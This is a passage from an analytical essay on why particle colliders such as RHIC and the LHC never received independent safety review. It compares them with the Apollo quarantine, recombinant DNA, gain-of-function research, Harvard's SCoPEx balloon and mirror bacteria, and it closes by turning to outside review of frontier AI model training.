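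The campaign's tone would have made an organisation with a reputation to protect hesitate to sign a joint letter. LHC-Kritik accused CERN of timing its announcements for Easter and April Fools' Day to avoid scrutiny. In 2015 the blog that carried LHC-Kritik's appeals also published an article calling the LHC the "ultimate weapon of mass destruction".

Other people made threats, which probably hardened physicists against the subject. Brian Cox, a physicist at Manchester, said members of the LHC team had received death threats, according to The New York Sun's *Scientists Get Death Threats Over Big Bang Experiment*. No known evidence connects the threats with the organised critics.

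An earlier scare followed a 1993 article in *Physics Today*, in which two physicists wrote that closed-door meetings had been held to decide whether to abort the Bevalac experiments. The FBI later listed both as possible targets of the Unabomber, who was mailing bombs to scientists and others. Kapusta, who had drafted the passage about the meetings for them, believed it was the reason they were listed. The authorities found no bombs in their mail and did not find their names in the bomber's papers.

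Physicists often treated the subject as a joke among themselves. Kapusta gave an after-dinner talk about it on a Danube cruise during a 2005 conference. He mentioned a British physicist whom a newspaper had quoted as saying he could not prove RHIC was safe. The physicist, who was on board, called out that the paper had misquoted him, and everyone laughed.

The scholars who wanted better procedures had credentials that the protesters lacked, but they had little reason to campaign. Calogero trusted the experts' conclusion and was not seriously worried. Kent thought the true risk might well be zero. Johnson took no position on whether RHIC should close. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten, so anyone persuaded by his book had good reason to work on AI before colliders. They published their arguments and moved on to other work,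 as academics usually do.

Most people who feared the machines wanted to stop them rather than create a permanent review procedure, an idea supported mostly by people who were not frightened. The 2010 request briefly brought the two groups together, since it relied on academic work and asked for a neutral assessment, and it got further than any other proposal.

### Whether people were simply reassured

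A simpler explanation is that people heard the evidence, found it convincing and lost interest. Gutierrez (2000), in *Doomsday Fears at RHIC*, blamed alarmist journalism for public fears about implausible disasters. If that is right, demand faded because the fear was mistaken, and Olson's theory isn't needed to explain it.

Much of the evidence supports this. Kapusta knew of no physicist who was truly worried, and CERN's 2008 report satisfied even Rees. Sympathetic journalists also tended to be reassured. Gizmodo's *Could a juiced-up particle accelerator destroy the Earth?* supported Johnson and Baram's call for a new study but judged the risk "exceptionally low". A mass movement was unlikely when even well-informed people who were willing to criticise the laboratories weren't alarmed.

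But Brookhaven answered the *Sunday Times* story in July 1999 with a press release saying there was "no chance" that RHIC would lead to disaster, as Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* reported. The panel assigned to examine the question did not finish until September, and its first report gave a reassurance that its members later withdrew. People who stopped worrying in 1999 were probably right about the physics, though some of what had reassured them was wrong.

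An earlier case suggests that people can fail to react even to a number that isn't reassuring. In 1959, the newspaper supplement *American Weekly* published Compton's three-in-a-million figure for the first atomic bombs, and Kent noted that no controversy followed. This is weak evidence, because the Trinity test had taken place fourteen years earlier and readers could no longer do anything about it.

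Reassurance about one experiment also didn't settle the critics' broader question. Someone can believe that RHIC is safe and still want an independent check on the next machine, which was roughly Kent's position. Confidence in one experiment explains why few people protested against it, but not why the governments that paid for colliders never asked for a modest permanent procedure, which would have cost little next to the machines. The lack of anyone pressing them seems the better explanation for that.

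Physicists did not object to oversight in general. Calogero found that some colleagues who answered his questions about colliders with jokes insisted that biologists needed supervision when they manipulated genes, because they thought those dangers were real.

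## Fear of setting a precedent

Physicists who wanted supervision for gene research had reasons to avoid it at their own accelerators. A laboratory that agreed to an outside review might seem to concede that its machine was dangerous. It might also invite objections to every later experiment, or lose time and money to a rival. Any of these fears could make a laboratory resist a permanent reviewer, even if its staff were certain the reviewer would find no danger. People seldom write such motives down, and much of the case for this explanation is therefore inference.

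### Conceding that the danger is real

The most direct evidence is the 1999 interview, reproduced by Johnson, in which Robert Jaffe described the dilemma of Brookhaven's director. Jaffe said that by taking the strangelet question seriously, the director was "also legitimizing it". Jaffe was talking about a panel that the director had appointed himself. It is reasonable to infer that an outside agency would have worried the director even more, but Jaffe didn't mention one.

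CERN faced a similar choice over Otto Rössler, a German scientist known for work on chaos theory. Rössler calculated that a black hole made at the LHC might destroy the Earth just over five years after the first full-energy collisions. CERN's scientists never replied formally, and their later safety papers did not cite him. According to *The Black Hole Case*, CERN was mindful of how a direct reply would look, and arranged for Hermann Nicolai of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics to comment instead. Nicolai found the argument invalid and inconsistent. CERN posted his comments on a website about its environmental record, away from its science and safety pages.

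Johnson guesses that CERN wanted to keep Rössler's name far from its research. But CERN may have chosen Nicolai simply because he was an expert on gravity who did not work there. Johnson similarly guesses that Giddings and Mangano answered the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga's criticism only once because they thought a longer exchange would make him look important. They may also just have considered the matter closed. Either way, people outside the field could not tell whether the specialists had refuted Plaga's remaining arguments or ignored them.

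### What to tell reporters

A scientist who calls a disaster extremely unlikely admits that it is possible, and a newspaper can print that admission without the context. Before the LHC started, its project leader, Lyn Evans, told reporters that a "huge army of scientists" was sleeping soundly. HeraldNet still added "probably" to its headline, *‘World will not end,’ probably*.

Some physicists avoided the problem by denying any risk. Don Lincoln of Fermilab wrote in a 2009 book that the LHC posed "precisely zero risk". Johnson points out that Lincoln also wrote in the book that "we simply don't know how gravity works in the realm of the ultrasmall". The two statements are compatible if the evidence from cosmic rays holds regardless of how gravity works. But claiming precisely zero risk also requires certainty that this evidence contains no mistake, and Ord and colleagues argue that no expert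 can be certain of that.

John Ellis of CERN took a different position in public. In February 2010 Dacey asked him whether physicists should stop giving the media statistics and just say there was no chance of disaster. "I'm a scientist," Ellis replied. "We deal in probabilities." Yet the 2008 safety report that Ellis co-wrote said black holes presented "no conceivable danger" and gave no probability. This wording protected CERN from headlines about a small chance of doomsday, but it left readers with no figure to compare with a limit on acceptable risk.

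### Objections without end

Lawyers call the fear of endless further claims the floodgates argument. Applied to research, the argument is that if a court or agency halts one experiment over a speculative danger, critics of other experiments will describe dangers too, and research in general will slow or stop.

In American law, a preliminary injunction is a court order that stops an activity until a trial is over, which can take years. Under one version of the test, a plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and show that refusing the order would do much more harm than granting it. When the alleged harm is the end of the world, this comparison always favors the plaintiff. The ruling then depends on whether the questions are serious, and a judge may have only ten days to prepare for a hearing on physics that few people understand. Johnson accepts that if judges always chose caution, they would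 become "marionettes" that frivolous objectors could use to halt any science too complicated for a layperson.

Weighing costs against benefits does not solve the problem, because a judge could stop or approve the same machine depending on whose guesses seemed better. Richard Posner estimated that RHIC would produce $2.1 billion in benefits over ten years and cost $1.7 billion. He put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10 million a year and the loss at $500 trillion, which adds an expected cost of $500 million over the ten years and gives the collider a net loss of $100 million. Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses with others that seemed equally reasonable, $3 billion for the benefits and $180 trillion for the loss, and got a net benefit of $1.1 billion.

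A federal appeals court used a version of the floodgates argument in the 1987 case about injuries from atmospheric nuclear tests, warning that re-examining the officials' safety decisions would "hamper the government in its future conduct of weapons tests". The case is only a loose parallel to a collider, because the court's concern was national security and the plaintiffs wanted compensation for past tests. Judges have also applied the legal exception used in that case to far more ordinary decisions, so they evidently did not need a special fear for the future of science to defer to officials. In 2012 another appeals court used it to reject a claim by a police bomb technician who was injured in a training exercise. She was leaning into a wrecked car when a government employee pulled on it with a winch, and the car struck her head.

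Physicists raised the argument too. Lincoln told Cartlidge that American trials can give weight to claims the science doesn't support, and that he would hate to see a project's fate "rest on a silver tongue".

Johnson responds by limiting review to a small class of dangers, which he calls catastrophic and irreversible ultrahazards. An ultrahazard combines a small trigger, a large force and a threat to neighbours. The law ordinarily lets people take such risks if they pay for any damage. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the court held that anyone who keeps something dangerous on their land does so "at his peril". But nobody could pay for the destruction of the Earth, so a court would have to act beforehand.

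The definition of an ultrahazard excludes even a threat as large as climate change, because whole societies take decades to cause it, whereas one collision could in theory make a strangelet. Johnson also notes that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of taking precautions against unproven dangers, considers such precautions sensible when the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible.

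This limit excludes most disputes about drugs, chemicals and factories, but it does not filter out bad arguments, since anyone can claim that an experiment might end the world. Johnson therefore also requires the danger to be plausible. He rejects the argument that today's physicists might be wrong because earlier ones believed the Sun went round the Earth, since that reasoning would block every experiment. Instead, he would have judges ask how long a theory has lasted and how quickly new papers are overturning old ones.

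By that standard the LHC does rather badly, since theorists had revised their views on black holes twice within a few years. Johnson's preliminary assessment was "unpromising for CERN", although he thought a disaster very unlikely. He also suggested using his method for nanotechnology, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence. Physicists could reasonably conclude that more experiments would face review than his definition implies.

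Experience with colliders partly tests the floodgates argument. Brookhaven's review did set a precedent. According to Cartlidge, CERN's director-general set up a group, which reported in 2003, to head off a similar reaction to the LHC. New theoretical work then led to the 2008 report. Ellis said that his colleagues had taken "months" out of their research to study the black holes. That was a real burden for a few theorists but small relative to a €6.3 billion machine, which neither review delayed. Ellis also told Cartlidge that every new speculation came back to the argument from cosmic rays, so later objections should have been easier to answer. But none of these reviewers could stop a machine, so the record can't show what would have happened if they could.

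### The price of a delay

Particle physicists had good reason to worry about money. In 1993 rising costs led Congress to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider, a partly built machine in Texas that would have been more powerful than the LHC. Fears for the Earth played no part, but the cancellation showed that Congress would abandon a collider after spending heavily on it.

CERN's future also depended on one machine. An agreement with the United States described the LHC as having "overriding priority" and vital importance for the laboratory, and by 2008 CERN had only a very limited programme of other research. Johnson concludes that a less than fully confident safety report might have delayed or even doomed the LHC. He writes that RHIC might likewise have faced "fiscal and political death" if Brookhaven had acknowledged a need for delay because of a risk of global destruction. The laboratories'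 dependence on their machines is documented, but no manager at Brookhaven or CERN is known to have given it as a reason for avoiding outside review.

The evidence for rivalry is weaker. CERN designed the LHC to outperform both Fermilab's proton collider and RHIC, so a long delay at Brookhaven could have helped CERN. Johnson writes that such a delay "could well have redounded to CERN", which might mean that CERN would have benefited. But he is explaining why three CERN theorists took an interest in RHIC's safety, so the phrase makes more sense if he meant that the trouble would have spread to CERN's own heavy-nucleus collisions. The theorists also declared RHIC safe, which fits a shared interest in avoiding alarm better than an attempt to hold back a competitor.

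An accident later showed that the LHC could survive a long delay. In September 2008, before any collisions, a faulty electrical connection caused an arc that punctured the system holding the liquid helium coolant. The escaping helium tore part of the machine from its anchors in the concrete floor. Repairs took more than a year, and CERN then decided to start at no more than half the design energy. Plaga had asked for a gradual increase in energy as a safety measure, and CERN adopted something similar for engineering reasons.

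The comparison has limits, because governments are used to funding repairs, while a delay to investigate whether the collider could destroy the world might have frightened them into withdrawing. But the accident makes it hard to argue that the LHC's schedule left no time for an outside review.

### Reports written to reassure

These fears could also affect the content of a safety report. Calogero and Rees complained that physicists writing about RHIC's safety had aimed to reassure the public rather than to be objective. Neither thought a disaster likely, so they had little reason to exaggerate this fault.

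Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, went further in a 2008 blog post that Johnson quotes. He called the RHIC review public relations and said that everyone had known in advance what answer it was supposed to give. He contrasted it with a more open-ended 1946 report, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs." The contrast is suggestive, but the 1946 report was written after the Trinity test had gone safely, and no collider depended on its conclusion.

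CERN's internal discussion supports part of the complaint. In August 2008 Ellis gave a talk at the laboratory meant "to provide the ammunition" staff could use to convince others that the LHC was safe. He said he worried more about whether the LHC was safe from humanity than whether humanity was safe from the LHC. He described the lawsuits and a poll in which most people thought the machine was not worth the risk, and he called Posner "really worrying". He said the best answer to the critics was to get the LHC working, because within weeks everyone would know that the safety report was right.

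A few quiet weeks could not have shown that, because in one scenario Giddings and Mangano considered, a black hole would take at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth. Ellis surely knew this, since he co-wrote the report that relied on their paper. His remark makes sense as a way to end a public argument, but not as evidence of safety.

The reports were more candid than this talk, since they included even the cases in which one line of evidence gave no reassurance. But Giddings and Mangano gave their paper to CERN's safety group before other physicists could see it. It became public a few months before the planned start, only after the Scientific Policy Committee had endorsed it.

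NASA was just as keen to reassure people about the Cassini probe, but the law required it to publish an environmental impact statement. The statement said that if the probe burned up while flying past the Earth, cancer deaths among those exposed would rise by 0.0005 percent. It also said that about a billion of those people would die of cancer anyway, so a reader could work out that this negligible-sounding increase meant 5,000 extra deaths.

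### Whether the fear was a cause in its own right

Laboratories did hold reviews, but fear of setting a precedent helps to explain why they held them late, chose the reviewers themselves and treated the result as something to announce. They could do this because nobody had the power to require anything else. If reviews had been triggered automatically, as under Kennedy's 1963 order, holding one would not have looked like a concession.

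Roy expressed this fear as plainly as anyone on record in warning against ever accepting a national licensing scheme. When governments insisted, CERN still accepted outside checks on radiation by French inspectors, used wording that protected its legal status, and went on building the LHC.

The fear mainly gave sponsors a motive to keep control, and it mattered because they were free to act on it. It may also have influenced the governments on CERN's Council, which could have required an outside review but had paid for the machine and stood to lose from a delay. No known record shows them giving that as a reason. An early review, as Calogero wanted, would have given them less to fear. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, made a related point in a 1989 environmental case, writing of a deep-rooted human instinct "not to tear down projects once they are built".

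## Fields that did get outside review, and what they had that physics lacked

In spaceflight and biology, outside review sometimes began before anyone had built much that a reviewer might have to tear down. These cases help test the five explanations. If a field faced an obstacle and got outside review anyway, that obstacle alone cannot explain why colliders never did.

Five cases are useful comparisons with physics: the quarantine of the first Moon crews, recombinant DNA, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, a Harvard test related to cooling the climate, and mirror-image bacteria. The possible harm varied enormously. Some biologists fear that mirror bacteria might kill almost everyone, while nobody thought the Harvard test could do so.

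### The Moon crews' quarantine

In the mid-1960s, health officials and advisers at the National Academy of Sciences pressed NASA about the risk of astronauts bringing back living organisms from the Moon. Most scientists expected the Moon to be lifeless, but nobody had a sample to test. NASA agreed to work with an Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, whose members came from NASA, the Public Health Service, the departments of Agriculture and the Interior, and the Academy. David Sencer, who ran the federal centre for communicable diseases, chaired it.

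Formally, the committee only advised NASA. But two of its member agencies already had legal powers to keep infected people and dangerous plant or animal material out of the country, which made their advice hard to ignore. NASA built a special laboratory in Houston and isolated the crews for three weeks, while technicians exposed mice, quail and plants to lunar dust.

The quarantine had a serious gap. Lifting the Apollo 11 capsule onto a ship with the crew sealed inside seemed too dangerous for the astronauts, so a diver opened the hatch at sea and passed in isolation suits. Any organisms in the cabin could have escaped into the Pacific, a risk the committee knew about in advance and accepted. NASA dropped the quarantine in 1971, after three crews had landed on the Moon and come home healthy.

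The duty remained after the committee ended, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmful changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. COSPAR, an international scientific body, publishes standards for space agencies to follow. The same concern now applies to samples from Mars.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some worried that a harmless bacterium might acquire dangerous genes and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, who had planned such an experiment himself, publicly asked colleagues to put off some of this work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set up an advisory committee that year. After a conference at Asilomar in California, NIH issued safety guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of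 its grants. Congress considered several bills on the subject but passed none.

The scientists at Asilomar largely kept the technical questions to themselves, but in 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents from outside the field to decide whether they should proceed. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research continue with a few extra precautions. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the idea that laypeople will simply refuse to allow an experiment that frightens them.

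NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated, and local biosafety committees took over most of the work. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the nearly 50-year-old guidelines with a policy on all biohazards. The draft would also cover privately funded research at any institution that receives NIH money. It would require every institution to give a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for four years at a time. NIH has no general power over private research, but few universities can afford to give up its grants.

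### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

The dispute over these experiments, often called gain-of-function research, became public in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how a federal advisory board first recommended publishing the papers without some details, but then had to choose between publishing them in full and not at all. The board ended up supporting publication. Researchers had meanwhile halted H5N1 work voluntarily, and they resumed it about a month before the government proposed new rules in February 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

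In 2014 a federal laboratory may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Both incidents undermined the claim that the best laboratories did not make such mistakes, though neither involved an enhanced virus. That October the government stopped funding several kinds of gain-of-function experiment.

The pause ended in December 2017, when a review by the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, replaced it. The reviewers saw only a handful of projects because the funding agency decided which ones to send them. NIH did not send them the bat-virus experiments it had helped fund in Wuhan, China, which it judged to fall outside the definition.

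COVID-19 and concern about those experiments led the White House to issue a broader policy in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that the policy was still narrower than an earlier proposal. Some researchers had wanted an independent agency to decide on risky experiments, while others feared rules that would stifle useful work without making anyone safer, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's oversight, gave the policy an A minus but told Zimmer and Mueller that he was disappointed by how little the public would learn about the experiments under review.

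Institutions had a year to prepare for the policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

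The replacement arrived almost eleven months late. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that would have any of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if the result could seriously harm society. For experiments that might have such effects, it sets out a sequence:

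1. The researcher states in writing whether the proposal might fall within the definition.
2. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work out of the banned category.
3. The funding agency checks the researcher's statement and sends the case to a single "independent third-party review body".
4. The body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides.
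5. If the risk grows during the research, the researcher must stop and report it.

The policy addresses one weakness of Kennedy's 1963 order, which relied on agencies to report their own experiments. The new body may audit up to a quarter of all statements that a project is harmless, and an institution that makes a false one can lose its federal life-science funding for five years. The body may not be fully independent, though, because the agencies that fund the research set it up, and it can include officials. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and their names will be public. An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members.

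The government had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to create the body. As of early December, there is no known announcement that it exists. Experiments already flagged as possibly dangerous stay on hold until NIH sets its own requirements, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

Under a definition near the end of the policy, research "has the potential" for a dangerous outcome only if experts think the outcome has more than a trivial chance of occurring. This excludes outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely", a distinction familiar from the collider debate. An experiment that might produce a strangelet would not qualify for review by that standard. Even in the field with the most elaborate procedure, an experiment can avoid review if specialists estimate that the risk is low enough.

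### Harvard's balloon

Solar geoengineering means reflecting a little sunlight back into space to cool the Earth, for example with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release a couple of pounds of material from a balloon and measure how it behaved. Legal Planet's *Maxing Out NEPA* finds that this is less than an airliner emits in one minute of flight.

The physical risk was therefore negligible. Opponents worried that a small experiment would lead to larger ones and eventually to use of the technique, or that politicians would treat it as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. American environmental law would not have required a serious review of these fears because, according to Legal Planet, it covers foreseeable physical effects but not distress about where research might lead.

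Harvard set up an outside advisory committee anyway, in 2019. The project's first flight, planned for June 2021 in northern Sweden, would have tested only the equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected. The committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and Harvard agreed. The flight never took place, and Harvard announced the end of the project in 2024.

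A committee with no legal power had stopped an experiment that was almost certainly harmless, but it had authority over only one research group. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without such a review, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban.

### Mirror bacteria

The case most like the colliders is mirror life, an experiment that has not yet happened. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost exclusively one form of each. A bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms might work normally, yet immune systems, viruses and predators that evolved to recognise ordinary molecules might fail to recognise it. It could then cause untreatable infections and spread through the environment without natural enemies. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*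 (Glickstein, 2026) summarises estimates that such a bacterium is 10 to 30 years away.

Scientists had known about the danger of mirror life for decades. In *Opening remarks* at a workshop, Smith (2025) recalled a 1992 letter in *Science* that urged anyone who might make such life to consider the danger first. The US National Science Foundation still awarded $4 million in 2019 to a team that wanted to design and build mirror cells, according to Ireland (2026) in *Danger in the mirror*.

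In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Some of them had worked towards mirror life themselves and had changed their minds. Nobody forced them to speak up, and no accident had occurred. Other bodies soon took positions:

- A statement at a 2025 conference named after Asilomar opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.
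- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
- The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to define red lines, in a brief summarised by United Nations University.
- The World Health Organization published guidance in February 2026. WHO (2026) reports that some scientists would already draw the line at mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would let a cell make its own mirror proteins.
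- The July 2026 American policy includes creating mirror organisms in the research that federal agencies may not fund, though it mentions them only in a footnote.
- RAND, an American research institute, urged the United States to renounce mirror life even if it suspects others of pursuing it. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, also recommend working with China early.

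None of this amounts to standing independent review. Ireland found no binding moratorium in February 2026, and Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe said scientists and officials were still "very much in the mode of self-regulation". An international working group is preparing policy recommendations, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. Its four chairs include a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration and the president of a Chinese research institute.

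The evidence is also less settled than the warnings suggest. Ireland reports that computer simulations support the worry about antibiotics, but whether mirror bacteria would escape the immune system is less certain. Some of the sugar molecules the immune system uses to tell threats from harmless cells already come in different mirror forms across species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert in London, wants researchers to test this directly, which they can do without making a mirror organism.

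### The six cases side by side

In the table, "present" means the obstacle existed in that field, whether or not people overcame it. The scores for pathogens describe the 2026 policy as written. All the scores involve judgment, and a reader could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| | Colliders | Apollo | Recombinant DNA | Pathogens | SCoPEx | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Obstacles** | | | | | | |
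| No outside authority | Present | Partly: quarantine powers existed | Present at first | Partly: rules covered some listed pathogens | Present | Present at first |
| Very low probability | Present | Present | Disputed | Disputed | Present for physical harm | Disputed |
| Claim to sole competence | Present | Weak | Present | Present | Weak | Weak |
| No organized demand | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
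| Fear of precedent | Present | Not evident | Present | Present | Present, but mostly about the experiment | Present |
| **Marks** | | | | | | |
| Sponsor does not choose reviewers | In part, once | Largely | In part | In part | In part | No reviewer |
| Sponsor does not control the trigger | No | Yes | Largely | In part | In part | No reviewer |
| Legal basis | No | Yes | Grant conditions | Presidential order and grant conditions | No | American funding ban only |
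| Power to delay or forbid | No | In part | Yes, over grants | In part: the funder decides | In practice | Funders can refuse |
| Fresh look after changes | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes, on paper | Yes | No reviewer |

### Obstacles that the other fields overcame

Biologists were as inclined as physicists to think that only they could judge their work. They had some reason, since predicting what a mutation will do to a virus takes training. But officials could appoint scientists from neighbouring fields instead of waiting for outsiders to get that training, and the 2026 policy asks for experts in ethics, law enforcement and public health alongside microbiologists.

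The probability of disaster did not determine which fields got outside review either, though a very small probability makes review less likely. The risks of gain-of-function work are hard to calculate, and scientists disagree about its benefits, according to Undark. The Moon quarantine is a better comparison with the colliders, because most experts thought a dangerous lunar organism very unlikely and NASA isolated the crews anyway. Physicists had stronger evidence, since cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years. Lunar meteorites had also reached Earth, but nobody had identified one when Apollo flew.

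No field started with a reviewer that had full authority over the experiment. Johnson's study of American agencies groups work on deadly viruses with RHIC as dangers that agencies largely judge for themselves. NIH worked around the lack of authority by attaching conditions to its grants, NASA by making an agreement between agencies, and Harvard by promising to listen. None of these arrangements needed a new law, but they are a weak basis for review. According to the 2026 policy, stopping privately funded gain-of-function research throughout the United States would require legislation.

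Fear of setting a precedent was also common, and biology gives it some support. James Watson signed Berg's 1974 letter and later regretted it. Fifty years after that letter, a review that began with a few flu experiments has grown into a ban covering seven kinds of research on any pathogen. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), published on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects officials paused in 2025 remain on hold, and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Lipsitch, who wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned the ban would hamper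 responses to future outbreaks.

A pandemic and the politics around it drove much of this expansion, and colliders are unlikely to face anything similar. Still, a physicist who feared that outside review would grow beyond its original purpose could cite this as an example.

In geoengineering, opponents of the SCoPEx experiment feared the precedent it would set, and their fear helped to create a review and then to stop the flight. Brookhaven and CERN, by contrast, had reason to fear the precedent of being reviewed.

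### What the reviewed fields had

Physics, like biology, had funders with the power to impose safety conditions. NIH could write safety rules into thousands of grants without anyone's permission, the Department of Energy paid for RHIC, and CERN's Council could set conditions when it approved a programme. The funders differed in what they stood to lose. NIH can refuse one virus experiment and spend the money on another, whereas CERN's member states had staked most of the laboratory's future on one machine.

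The number of laboratories in a field seems to matter more for how long outside review lasts than for whether it begins. NASA was the only American agency sending people to the Moon, and SCoPEx was a single project, yet both got outside committees, which ended when their work ran out. Recombinant DNA research spread to thousands of laboratories, and its guidelines have survived for half a century because reviewers had a steady supply of cases. The White House's procedure for nuclear launches lasted for a similar reason, while its rule on other experiments went unused. A new collider is built perhaps once every decade or two, so a permanent panel for colliders alone would be idle most of the time.

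Accidents matter less to whether a field gets outside review than the history of safety law suggests. Of these fields, only pathogen research had a series of them. The Moon quarantine, the recombinant DNA guidelines and the warnings about mirror bacteria all came before anyone had been hurt. But these dangers were easy to picture, because everybody has been ill and most people have heard of plagues, whereas nobody has seen a strangelet turn ordinary matter into strange matter.

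Governments also already employed people to prevent epidemics, so when NASA or a virologist proposed something risky, epidemiologists and health officials had the knowledge and standing to object. Immunologists likewise objected to mirror bacteria. Ruslan Medzhitov of Yale told the American immunologists' association that an accidental escape could devastate the whole world (AAI 2025). Particle physics has no neighbouring profession whose job is to protect people from its mistakes.

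Scientists asked for restrictions or outside advice in all five cases. In the recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria cases, some of them had planned to do the experiments themselves. Those scientists gave up something by speaking out, which made them hard to dismiss as cranks or rivals. Calogero, Rees and Kent asked for better procedures at colliders, but they did not run the machines and did not act together. Nobody who worked on RHIC or the LHC is known to have asked for an outside reviewer with power over the collider.

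The mirror biologists also found money for organising, whereas the critics of the LHC had volunteers and a blog. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund pays for meetings and provides staff for the Carnegie working group. In the first half of 2026 it supported discussions among immunologists and national ethics councils, and planned others with African science academies and an American commission on biological threats, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026). Such funding addresses the collective-action problem that Olson described. If a donor covers the costs, a few dozen experts can press for protection that benefits billions of people who never join.

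Researchers can also get most of the hoped-for benefits of mirror biology, such as medicines that the body breaks down more slowly, from mirror molecules without making a living mirror cell. They would therefore lose little by giving up that dangerous step. Collider physicists had no such option, because a collider's feared product and its useful data come from the same collisions. At a 2026 panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping global frameworks, and mirror biology allows such a line, at the creation of living cells.

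### How far the comparison goes

These six hand-picked cases cannot prove what causes outside review. Five were chosen because they produced some kind of outside review or restriction, so they cannot show how often the same conditions led to nothing. Scientists have sometimes asked for rules without getting them, as with radio messages to possible alien civilisations. In 2015 a group of scientists and others called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages, but no review body followed and others kept transmitting.

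The cases also influenced one another. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria knew about Asilomar, and a later generation met there on the conference's fiftieth anniversary. NIH's experience with recombinant DNA shaped how it handled viruses. Perhaps biologists kept copying one early success, and physicists had none to copy.

Outside review was only partly successful even in the fields that had it. NASA's quarantine leaked at sea, the 2017 virus reviewers saw few cases, the 2024 policy was replaced before it had a record to judge, and Make Sunsets bypassed the kind of outside advice that SCoPEx had accepted. Most of these arrangements would look weak compared with the agencies that approve new drugs.

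Within those limits, the comparison suggests that the lack of organized demand ranks first among the five explanations, because it is the only obstacle in the table that colliders faced and the other five fields did not. Successful demands for review came from scientists and officials with standing, often supported by wider public concern. Protest from outside the profession achieved little at CERN.

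The low probability of catastrophe ranks second, mainly because it helps explain why there was no demand for review. Biologists who disagreed openly about the danger gave officials a reason to step in. Nearly all collider physicists agreed that their machines were safe, and they were probably right, so few saw a need to ask for a reviewer.

Lack of authority ranks third. Other fields started reviews without it, but this left most of their reviewers dependent on a funder or university that could withdraw its support. CERN's treaty protection made the problem harder to solve there, but not impossible.

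The fourth factor is fear of precedent. Scientists in most of the fields had this fear, and it probably narrowed and delayed the rules, as when the White House issued a 2024 policy narrower than its 2023 proposal. It did not prevent review where enough of their colleagues wanted it.

Finally, physicists claimed that only they were competent to judge their experiments. Biologists made much the same claim, but NIH and the city of Cambridge still found ways to review their work. Black hole physics may be harder for an outsider to follow than bacterial biology, but a collider reviewer could have hired physicists with no stake in the collider.

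## Who can review or stop the training of a frontier AI model

NIH could impose outside review on biologists because it paid for much of their research. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, raise their own money, so no science funder can attach conditions to it. Anyone who wants to review their work needs either a law that binds private firms or the companies' consent. By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed such laws, and the American and British governments were testing models by agreement. None of these arrangements requires a company to get outside approval before it starts training a model.

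### How training resembles a collider experiment

A model starts as a very large set of numbers. In pretraining, the first main stage, computers adjust these numbers for weeks or months to make the model better at predicting text and other data. Engineers choose the data and the method, but they discover much of what the finished model can do only by testing it.

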